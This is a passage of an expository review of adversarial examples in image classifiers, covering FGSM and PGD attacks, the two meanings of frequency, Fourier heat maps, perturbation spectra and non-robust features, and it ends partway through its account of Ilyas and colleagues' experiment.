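# High-frequency sensitivity in neural networks: adversarial examples, model capacity and compression

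## Adversarial examples and the two meanings of frequency

A neural network image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each possible label. The best classifiers have sometimes beaten people on standard test sets, but they also fail in a way that people do not. Someone who knows the network can alter a photograph so slightly that it looks the same to the eye, and the network will give it a wrong label, often with high confidence. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced such images for every network they studied and called them adversarial examples.

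The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, since random noise of the same size as an adversarial change does very little. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with changes whose standard deviation was about 0.06, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly.

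Researchers still disagree about why such directions exist. One long-standing explanation is that networks respond too strongly to fine, rapidly varying patterns, such as grain and faint edges, that people barely see. Researchers state it in terms of frequency, which has two easily confused meanings in this literature.

### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

Write x for an image, y for its correct label and θ for the network's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network is about that image, and training lowers it. An attacker tries to raise it, by looking for the change δ that solves

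maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

If the network then mislabels x + δ, the attacker has an adversarial example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) based its account of both attack and defence on this maximization. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier searched for the shortest δ that would produce a chosen wrong label. Their search gives a distance for each image, whereas the maximization tests whether an attack succeeds within a fixed limit.

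The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker may spread across the image or concentrate in one place. Budgets are usually given as fractions of 255 because digital images commonly store brightness in 256 steps. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021), for instance, used ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, almost the same as turning a single black pixel white,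 though a viewer would spot the white pixel at once.

The cheapest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by considering a linear score, a weighted sum of n pixels whose weights have average magnitude m. The sign step shifts this score by εmn. For a fixed ε, the shift grows with the number of pixels, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. The step is exactly the worst change the ℓ∞ budget ε allows for a two-class linear classifier, but only an approximation to it for a deep network, because FGSM treats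 the loss as linear across the whole budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel's total change to ±ε. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from random points within the budget, up to 100,000 times for a single image, and the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that PGD does nearly as well as any attack using only gradients can. They acknowledged that this isn't a proof, because an isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist.

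Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the training inputs are attacked afresh at each step, to train a CIFAR-10 network that labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. These figures are from 2017 and are included only to show that accuracy fell as the attack got stronger. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst permitted change, so a weak attack overstates the model's robustness. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on one model and uses it against another. The same network scored 64.2% when the seven-step attack was computed on an independently trained copy.

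### Spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, and the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform finds how much of each pattern the image contains. For one colour channel X with H rows and W columns, Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used the form

F[k, l] = (1/√(HW)) · Σₕ Σ_w X[h, w] · e^(−2πi(kw/W + lh/H)).

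For k and l up to half the image's width and height, k and l count the cycles that a pattern completes across the image and down it, and this count is the pattern's spatial frequency. The size of the complex number F[k, l] is the pattern's strength, and its angle determines where the light and dark bands fall. Broad shading needs only a few cycles, edges and grain need many, and the k = l = 0 term represents the average brightness. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold is a checkerboard of alternating light and dark pixels. The inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly. With the scaling above, the transform also preserves ℓ2 length, so one can divide an ℓ2 budget among frequencies without changing its size, which is not generally possible with an ℓ∞ budget.

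A filter transforms the image into frequency components, sets some of them to zero and transforms the result back. A low-pass filter keeps only the low spatial frequencies, which blurs the picture, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high ones. Papers divide low from high in different ways, so "high frequency" means something slightly different in each. Jo and Bengio kept everything within a circle of radius r around the lowest frequency. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, kept a square of width B. Maiya and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, and split its 64 frequency bands in half.

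Natural images hold most of their energy at low spatial frequencies. Jo and Bengio cite a power law in which a component's power falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so a pattern ten times finer has about a hundredth of the power. They filtered SVHN, a set of 32×32 photographs of house numbers, to keep only the frequency components within a radius of 4.25. The digits stayed recognizable with 61 of the 1,024 components, about 6%.

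Random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has equal energy at every frequency, but Yin and colleagues count it as a high-frequency corruption because photographs have so little energy at high frequencies. An adversarial perturbation can likewise be high-frequency relative to natural images and still have plenty of its energy at low frequencies.

### Function frequency

The other meaning of frequency describes the classifier rather than the image. As an image changes steadily in one direction, the classifier has low frequency along that line if its score drifts slowly, and high frequency if the score rises and falls many times. Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit the low-frequency components of a function first during training, concerns this second meaning and is not a preference for blurry images.

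Two artificial scores separate the meanings completely. Both take a grey 32×32 image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The checkerboard score adds up all the pixels in an image, with a plus sign on the black squares of a chessboard and a minus sign on the white ones. Brightening the whole image evenly doesn't change the score, because the pluses and minuses cancel. The same is true of adding any other wave pattern except the checkerboard itself, which is the finest pattern there is. Yet the score is a linear function of the pixels, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the space of images and never oscillates.

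The brightness score is sin(200 × mean brightness). Stripes and checkerboards do not change the mean, so the score responds only to uniform brightness, the lowest spatial frequency. But it oscillates about 32 times as the image goes from black to white. Shifting every pixel by 4/255, which nobody would notice, changes the argument of the sine by 200 × 4/255 ≈ 3.14, or half a cycle, so the score reverses sign.

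An attacker can fool either score within ordinary perturbation budgets. A faint checkerboard of amplitude 8/255 shifts the checkerboard score by about 32. A low-pass filter would block that attack, but it would also remove everything the score measures, and it would not protect the brightness score. A smoother function would protect the brightness score but not the checkerboard score, which has no oscillation to smooth away. A finding about one kind of frequency therefore does not carry over to the other without further argument, which papers do not always provide.

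### Capacity, steepness and compression

A model's capacity is the range of functions it can represent. Researchers often approximate it by the model's width or number of parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function as closely as desired, including functions that resist attack. This does not guarantee that training will find such a function.

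The Lipschitz constant of a function is the greatest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, or equivalently the smallest L for which ‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖ for every x and r. It measures how steep the function is, which is different from how much it oscillates. In the ℓ2 norm, the checkerboard score has a Lipschitz constant of 32 and the brightness score has one of 6.25, although only the brightness score oscillates.

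Szegedy and colleagues bounded a network's Lipschitz constant layer by layer. A layer with the common rectifier activation, which replaces negative values with zero, can magnify a change by no more than the operator norm of its weight matrix, which in the ℓ2 norm is the matrix's largest singular value. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole network. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the eight weight layers had bounds between 2.75 and 11, with a product of roughly 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that although small bounds rule out adversarial examples, large bounds like this one do not show that any exist, because there may be no input that reaches the worst case in every layer.

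Engineers compress trained networks to save memory and computing time, and three methods are relevant here. Pruning removes weights, sometimes whole neurons or filters at a time. Low-rank factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of thinner matrices. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. All three act on the model, whereas JPEG compression acts on the image.

### Three forms of the claim

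The weak form of the claim is that networks are more sensitive to fine detail than people are. It does not explain what causes adversarial examples, and even this limited claim may not hold for every network design. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, are most sensitive to the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another, were more sensitive to the low and middle frequencies.

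The strong form adds that this sensitivity is why adversarial examples exist, so a network deprived of fine detail should be hard to fool. The weak form does not imply this, because a network could be most sensitive at high frequencies and still be sensitive at all others. There are also rival explanations that don't involve spatial frequency. One is the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. If the weights in the checkerboard score were all positive, brightening every pixel by 8/255 would still move the score by 32, because the effect depends on the number of pixels and the size of the weights. *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks* offers another explanation, with a proof that when inputs have d dimensions, a network's robustness can be as little as 1/√d of the best achievable.

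The extended form holds that capacity and compression change a network's sensitivity to high frequencies, and therefore its exposure to attack. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) addresses compression. On capacity, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) narrowed a bottleneck inside vision transformers to a fifth of its full relative width. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with ordinary corruptions such as blur fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, while adversarial robustness was low at every width. The paper concludes that vulnerability is not due only to a shortage of capacity. That seems plausible, but robustness was already low at full width, so it had little room to fall.

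People inferred that adversarial perturbations are fine detail because humans cannot see the perturbations and are poor at seeing fine detail. Early experiments with JPEG, which discards mostly fine detail, seemed to support this. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked an ImageNet classifier with FGSM at 1/255, and the average probability it gave to its original label fell from about 0.6 to below 0.15. Saving the attacked images as JPEGs raised it to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, JPEG compression recovered almost none of the lost probability. They hypothesized that attacks push images off the set of natural JPEG pictures, but wrote that they did not yet understand why the small attacks failed. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) named the suppression of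 high-frequency content as the main reason such compression helped.

Jo and Bengio had meanwhile studied what networks learn by training convolutional networks on ordinary images and testing them on low-pass filtered versions that people could still recognize. Accuracy dropped by 18 points or more in some cases, which suggested that the networks relied on surface statistics that people don't need.

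In 2019, Yin and colleagues described the high-frequency account as a common hypothesis and disputed it, noting that the defences built on it had failed. Maiya and colleagues called it a misconception. They argued that the early success of blurring and JPEG had encouraged confirmation bias, and that running most of the experiments on CIFAR-10 had contributed. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) still cites reliance on high-frequency features as the reason models are vulnerable to slight distortions.

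## How sensitivity at each spatial frequency is measured

Researchers commonly measure how a network responds to each spatial frequency in two ways. One is to add a wave pattern of a chosen frequency to test images and count the network's mistakes. The other is to compute an adversarial perturbation and measure which frequencies it contains. The two methods can give quite different results for the same network. Researchers have also plotted results from the second method on different scales, which accounts for some of the disagreement in the literature.

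### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map charts a model's error under noise of one spatial frequency at a time. To make one, Yin and colleagues picked a frequency (i, j) and built a pattern Uᵢⱼ that contains nothing else. Its Fourier transform is zero except at (i, j) and at the mirror-image point across the centre of the spectrum, since the transform of any real-valued image has this symmetry. As a picture, the pattern is a set of evenly spaced stripes. They scaled it to an ℓ2 length of 1, so that no frequency had an advantage in size, and then disturbed each test image X:

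X̃ = X + r · v · Uᵢⱼ.

Here v is the length of the noise, and r is randomly +1 or −1, where −1 swaps the light and dark stripes. Each colour channel gets its own noise. The colour of the point (i, j) shows the share of disturbed images that the network mislabels. Repeating the test for every frequency fills in the chart, which has the lowest frequencies at the centre.

Yin and colleagues' results are for networks of 2019. On CIFAR-10, they set v to 4, averaged over 1,000 test images and compared three versions of the same network. One was trained naturally, without added noise or attacks, one was trained on images with random Gaussian noise, and one was trained adversarially. The naturally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest. When Yin and colleagues confined noise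 of length 8 to a narrow band around the lowest frequency, the naturally trained network's error rate was less than half that of either of the others.

The ImageNet test used the whole validation set, with v set to 15.7. Training with Gaussian noise again lowered error at high frequencies and raised it at low ones. The test did not include an adversarially trained network. The third network was trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, and had the largest region of low error around the centre of the chart.

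These noise levels are well above the usual adversarial budgets. If each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture receives noise of length 4, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is about 32/255, four times the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For the ImageNet setting, the change is about 18/255, compared with a common budget of 4/255. A heat map therefore measures the response to a fairly strong, visible pattern. Patterns of equal length can also differ in visibility, depending on their frequency. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020) modelled the smallest change a person would notice in each of 64 frequency bands, and the thresholds differed by a factor of about eleven.

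Heat maps help explain how networks perform on images with ordinary damage. Yin and colleagues tested the same three CIFAR-10 networks on standard corruptions, averaging the results over five severity levels. Compared with photographs, shot noise and impulse noise have much of their energy at high frequencies, while fog and loss of contrast mostly change low frequencies.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Naturally trained | Trained with Gaussian noise | Adversarially trained |
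|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

The pattern matches the heat maps, although part of the adversarially trained network's loss on fog and contrast comes from its lower accuracy on clean images.

A network's heat map does not always predict its accuracy on corrupted images. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The network's heat map improved at low frequencies, as expected, but its accuracy on actual fog got worse. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the naturally trained network. Real fog has a structure that depends on the image, and the heat map leaves that structure out because it only measures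 responses to isolated waves. Yin and colleagues suspected that it is also harder to make a network insensitive to low frequencies, because natural images hold so much of their information there.

Researchers still use the method. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) averages the heat maps of pruned networks into one performance loss for low frequencies and another for high frequencies. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar test to models that take both images and text. It first measures how well a model detects patterns at each frequency, then adds Gaussian noise filtered to one frequency band at a time, with the same root-mean-square size in every band. Two InternVL3 models lost the most accuracy when the noise was at the frequencies where they detected patterns best. The paper calls this noise adversarial, but it is random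 and does not come from a search for the most damaging pattern in each band.

### Attacks with a single wave

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) independently developed a similar chart in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* and turned it into an attack. Their single Fourier attack adds one wave to every image and clips the result to the valid pixel range. The attacker tries different frequencies on a batch of images and keeps the one that changes the most predictions. The attacker needs only the network's predicted labels, not its weights, gradients or training data.

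The wave is a universal perturbation, a single change that fools a model on many inputs. Tsuzuku and Sato measured success by the fool ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, the most effective wave for each CIFAR-10 network had a fool ratio between 51% and 82% across four architectures, compared with 5% to 8% for random noise within the same limit. Changing one pixel by the full black-to-white range had almost no effect.

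On ImageNet, one fixed wave was used against four different networks. It changed 35% to 50% of their predictions at a perturbation limit of 10/255 and 62% to 76% at 20/255. Random noise at 20/255 changed no more than 20%, less than the wave did at half that limit. The best universal perturbations that other researchers had computed by optimization were stronger than the wave at 10/255, changing 46% to 65% of predictions, but computing them required access to a model.

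Tsuzuku and Sato found that ImageNet networks were most sensitive at middle frequencies and fairly robust at high ones, while Yin and colleagues described their network as highly sensitive everywhere except at the lowest frequencies. These results are more compatible than they look, because Yin and colleagues' main ImageNet chart includes only the central 63×63 square of the spectrum. That square stops at 31 cycles across the image, whereas a 224-pixel image can hold 112, so much of what looks high in the chart is in the middle of the full range. Their full-spectrum chart, made with much stronger noise of length 40, shows error rates of at least 95% in a large area around the lowest frequencies, which fits with Tsuzuku and Sato's result.

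The layouts are also easy to confuse, because Tsuzuku and Sato put the high frequencies at the centre, while Yin and colleagues put them at the edges. Yin and colleagues gave every wave the same ℓ2 length. Tsuzuku and Sato instead gave every wave the same ℓ∞ limit, under which a checkerboard has about 1.4 times the ℓ2 length of a typical set of stripes, so charts from the two papers can't be compared point by point.

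### The spectrum of a perturbation

For the second measurement, Yin and colleagues ran the PGD attack on every test image and subtracted the clean image from each successful adversarial example, leaving only the perturbation. They then took the Fourier transform of each perturbation and averaged the magnitudes at each frequency. For the naturally trained network, the average magnitude was roughly the same at every frequency. They still described the perturbations as high-frequency, in the same relative sense that random noise is.

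Both descriptions are correct. Suppose a photograph follows the inverse-square rule for power, and a coarse pattern of one cycle has an amplitude of 10. A pattern of ten cycles then has an amplitude of 1. A flat perturbation that adds 0.1 to each changes both equally in absolute terms, but it changes the coarse pattern by 1% and the fine one by 10%. The difference is similar for whole images. In a 32×32 picture, the lower half of the frequency range in each direction contains about a quarter of the components, and so about a quarter of a flat perturbation's energy. Under the inverse-square rule, the same region holds roughly three quarters of a photograph's energy, even excluding its average brightness.

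Researchers who group frequencies into bands also have to choose whether to sum or average the energy in each band. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) divides the spectrum of perturbations on ImageNet-sized images into octaves, such as 28 to 56 cycles and 56 to 112. Each octave contains about four times as many components as the one below it, so summing the energy in each octave makes a flat spectrum appear to rise steeply towards high frequencies. Averaging over the components in each octave avoids this distortion.

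This explains several reports that seem to conflict. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* finds that adversarial examples differ from natural images mainly at high frequencies. Its chart plots the logarithm of the ratio between the attacked image's amplitude and the clean image's. In the example above, the flat perturbation could raise the coarse pattern's amplitude by a factor of at most 1.01 and the fine pattern's by a factor of at most 1.1. On this chart, a flat perturbation would therefore show the largest differences at high frequencies. The result is compatible with the flat spectrum that Yin and colleagues measured, and it does not show that the perturbation itself is concentrated at high frequencies.

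*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used wavelet packets, which split an image into a lower and an upper frequency band, then split each band again in the same way. Three rounds gave eight bands, and the cosine similarity between the clean and the attacked image was computed in each. After the first split, similarity was lower in the upper band, which is the familiar result. After the third, it was lowest in the upper half of the lowest quarter of the spectrum, a band that is still low in absolute terms, at roughly an eighth to a quarter of the highest frequency. Zhang and colleagues concluded that significant perturbations are in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands.

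Cosine similarity is also a relative measure, because the same perturbation lowers it more where the image is weak. A perturbation equally strong at every frequency should therefore produce the lowest similarity in the highest-frequency band, where photographs have the least energy. Zhang and colleagues found only the third-lowest similarity in the band they identify as the highest, which suggests that their attacks, FGSM and PGD, concentrated some strength at moderately low frequencies.

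The attack's norm also affects the measurement. An ℓ∞ attack usually keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and Maiya and colleagues pointed out that this moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies. For example, if the gradient is a single smooth wave, its sign is a square wave, which has only about 81% of its energy at the original frequency. The other 19% is at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of that frequency. Some of the fine detail in an ℓ∞ perturbation therefore comes from taking the sign and doesn't reflect which frequencies the network responds to. An ℓ2 attack doesn't have this problem because it follows the gradient without taking signs.

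### How adversarial training moves the spectrum

When Yin and colleagues repeated the measurement on an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, with a spectrum resembling that of natural images. This is probably because attacks can remove fine patterns more easily than coarse ones. An attack that can add an amplitude of 1 at any frequency can cancel a fine pattern with an amplitude of 1, but it can weaken a coarse pattern with an amplitude of 10 by only a tenth. A network that relies on the fine pattern therefore keeps making mistakes during adversarial training, so training reduces its response to that pattern. The loss then depends more on coarse patterns, so its gradient and the attacks that follow it contain more low frequencies.

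Maiya and colleagues disputed that this shift is universal. They examined the gradient of the network's highest score with respect to the perturbation, which avoids the distortion from taking signs. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved this gradient from high frequencies to low ones. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, the gradients of naturally trained networks were already at low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them further. The direction of the change was the same on all three datasets, but only the CIFAR-10 gradients started at high frequencies, so the size of the shift depends on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly finds that the spectrum depends on both the dataset and the frequencies the model relies on most.

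The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) lists greater vulnerability to low-frequency perturbations as a disadvantage of both adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise. The heat maps for CIFAR-10 support this disadvantage for waves of random sign at the very lowest frequencies. However, Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training on ImageNet and TinyImageNet improved robustness across the spectrum when they confined attacks to one frequency at a time.

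### Filtering and swapping parts of adversarial examples

A perturbation's spectrum shows how strong it is at each frequency, but not how much damage each frequency does. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) measures damage more directly by removing frequency components from finished adversarial examples. Chen, Yang and colleagues computed attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, then passed the attacked images through a low-pass filter and raised the cut-off in steps. They did the same to clean images to separate the harm done by the attack from the harm done by blurring.

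With very strong filtering, convolutional networks had similarly low accuracy on clean and attacked images. As the filter let through more detail, accuracy on clean images kept rising, but accuracy on attacked images peaked at around 40% and then fell to zero. Most of the attack's effect on these networks therefore came from the middle and high frequencies. Vision transformers' accuracy on attacked images began to fall while the filter still let through only low and middle frequencies, and a gap of 10 to 20 points between clean and attacked images was already present near the bottom of the range. Similar patterns appeared on two other datasets and with three other attacks.

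Filtering also removes information that a network needs, so Chen, Yang and colleagues added a cleaner test. They combined the attacked image's components below a cut-off frequency with the clean image's components above it, then did the reverse. Each resulting image has a full range of frequencies but contains only part of the perturbation. The middle and high frequencies of the adversarial example caused most of the loss of accuracy in a standard convolutional network, whereas the low and middle frequencies caused most of it in an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. This is stronger evidence for the shift than a spectrum alone, because the test measures changes in accuracy.

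The paper concludes that filtering out the damaging frequencies can effectively reduce a convolutional network's vulnerability. This claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because the attacks targeted the unfiltered network. An attacker who knew about the filter could target the frequencies that pass through it. Even without such an attacker, the best cut-off left most of the attacked images misclassified.

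Another approach measures how much each frequency band contributes to correct predictions. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) treats the bands as players in a cooperative game and computes each band's Shapley value, which is the average gain in information about the label from adding that band to each combination of the others. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, combined these values into a single robustness score for each model, which correlated with prediction errors under adversarial attack. However, the values describe which bands a model uses, and a correlation across models does not rule out a small, damaging perturbation in a band that contributes little.

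### Low-frequency perturbations without strong robustness

Even if perturbations of robust networks tend to be low-frequency, a comparison by Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) suggests caution in treating a low-frequency spectrum as a sign of robustness. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, they froze a diffusion model, a type of model that learns to generate images by removing noise from corrupted ones, and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations for CIFAR-10 images. They then ran PGD on this classifier, a standard network and an adversarially trained one, and compared the spectra of the perturbations.

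Like the adversarially trained network, the classifier built on diffusion activations had much less high-frequency content in its perturbations than the standard network. It also resisted small perturbations better than the standard network, but against larger ones it still needed adversarial training to reach competitive robustness. Huang and colleagues had fixed the random noise that the diffusion model normally adds to its input, so the partial robustness was not simply a result of randomness interfering with the attack.

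Two networks can have similar perturbation spectra and very different robust accuracy. A spectrum shows how an attack's perturbation is distributed across frequencies. Attacks usually use the largest perturbation allowed, whatever the network, so the spectrum contains little information about how large a perturbation the attack needs to succeed. Yin and colleagues also warned that the statistics of adversarial perturbations depend on how the attacker constructs them. An attack with a different norm, starting point or set of permitted frequencies may find another perturbation that works just as well.

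### The gap between noise and the worst case

Heat maps have a different weakness. They test one wave at a time and don't search for the most harmful stripe position, since the random sign only swaps the light and dark stripes. An attacker can combine all the waves and choose each one's strength and position to suit the image.

Suppose a classifier uses a linear score on a grey 32×32 image, with weights spread evenly over all 1,024 wave patterns. A single wave of length 4 then changes the score by only 1/32 (1/√1,024) as much as the worst perturbation of the same length. The classifier could therefore pass the heat map test at every frequency with noise of length 4 and still fail against a perturbation that combines all the waves and is only slightly longer than 4/32, or 0.125.

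Random noise is an even weaker test. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared it with a gradient-based attack on networks trained to tell apart two CIFAR-10 classes at a time. The attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack found. The median share of images on which at least one of the 2,000 caused an error was 0.17% when the radius was twice that length, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. On a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of images, and random noise up to ten times as long caused errors on only 2.5% of those.

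The number of dimensions explains this. When an image is close to a flat boundary between two classes, an attacker moves it straight towards the boundary, but a random change of length R in n dimensions typically moves it only about R/√n in that direction. The square root of n is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet photograph. Sutton and colleagues proved that, for an image near a locally flat boundary, the chance that random noise crosses it shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. The 41% for CIFAR-10 is far higher than a single flat boundary would produce, which suggests that the boundaries curve or that the attack did not always find the shortest route.

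The same gap affects what one can infer from networks trained with Gaussian noise. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 heat maps, noise training and adversarial training brought similar improvements at high frequencies. But when Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with random noise, even large amounts did not significantly reduce the networks' susceptibility to adversarial attack, and accuracy fell sharply.

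## Predictive fine detail in the training data

Heat maps and perturbation spectra describe how a trained network responds to fine detail, but they don't explain why training produces that response. One proposed cause is that fine detail in the training images helps to predict the label. If so, a network trained only for accuracy will learn to use it, even though people barely see it and an attacker can easily change it. There is good evidence that fine detail predicts labels, but the evidence that it accounts for most adversarial examples is weaker and varies with the dataset.

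### Predictions from high frequencies alone

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the Fourier transform to split CIFAR-10 images into two parts. The low-frequency part kept every component within a radius r of the lowest frequency, and the high-frequency part kept the rest. With r = 12, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, while the high-frequency part is barely visible. They trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on unfiltered images and then tested it on both parts. In eight test images chosen as illustrations, the network labelled the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part incorrectly, which is the opposite of what a person would do.

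Eight selected images show that this can happen, but not how often. To check whether the network was just responding to noise, Wang and colleagues also split images by singular value decomposition, a common way to remove noise. Far fewer images then showed the same reversal, which the researchers took as a sign that the network was using more than random noise.

In a larger test, they trained an object detector on unfiltered photographs from COCO, a standard collection. Its mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, was 35.6% on the original photographs. With r = 128, it was 27.5% on the low-frequency parts and 10.7% on the high-frequency parts. Some of the loss on the low-frequency parts is unsurprising, because people also need detail to recognize small objects. But in 1,684 images, the detector recognized some objects better without fine detail, which is harder to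 explain.

Wang and colleagues also argued formally that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose a person's label for an image x depends only on its low-frequency part, and the network labels x and that part differently. If the network is right about x, it must be wrong about the low-frequency part, which has the same correct label. The network therefore can't be both accurate on x and robust to all changes up to size ε if ε exceeds the distance between x and its low-frequency part. The argument is valid, but that distance can be much larger than an ordinary perturbation budget. For example, removing the high frequencies from a sharp edge can change nearby pixels by far more than 8/255.

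In another experiment, they trained new networks on only one part of each image and tested them on the unfiltered test images. Networks trained on low-frequency parts reached 61.7% accuracy with a radius of r = 4 and 77.1% with r = 16, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training. Networks trained on high-frequency parts reached 20.0% with r = 4 and between 9% and 13% with larger radii, compared with 10% for random guessing. All of these networks labelled at least 93% of their own training images correctly.

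This test was harder for the networks trained on high-frequency parts, so it doesn't prove that fine detail is almost useless for new images. Those networks had never seen the strong low-frequency content of the test images, which could have overwhelmed whatever they had learned. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the same filter during training and testing. With severe high-pass filtering, an ImageNet network still reached about 50% accuracy across a thousand classes, compared with 76.2% for their network for unfiltered images. The remaining detail was so faint that the researchers had to rescale the images to make it visible. With severe low-pass filtering, which reduced the photographs to blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

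Fine detail in ImageNet photographs therefore contains a lot of information about the label. That doesn't show how much an ordinary network uses it, since the network trained on high-pass filtered images had nothing else to learn from. An ordinary network can also use shapes and colours, and some evidence suggests that it learns coarse patterns first. Wang and colleagues tracked a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on low-pass filtered copies of its training images. With r = 4, the network labelled about 40% of the copies correctly after one pass through the training set. They also shuffled the labels, so that no pattern predicted them and the network had to memorize each image. It then learned almost nothing from coarse patterns. They suggested that networks learn coarse patterns early because those patterns predict labels more reliably, and pick up fine detail later to gain further accuracy.

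### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made a broader argument about predictive patterns that people don't notice. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

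E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets of ordinary-looking pictures whose labels all looked wrong to a person. They took an image of, say, a dog, computed a small adversarial perturbation that made a standard network classify it as another class, such as cat, and saved the altered image with the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these altered images and labels, and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

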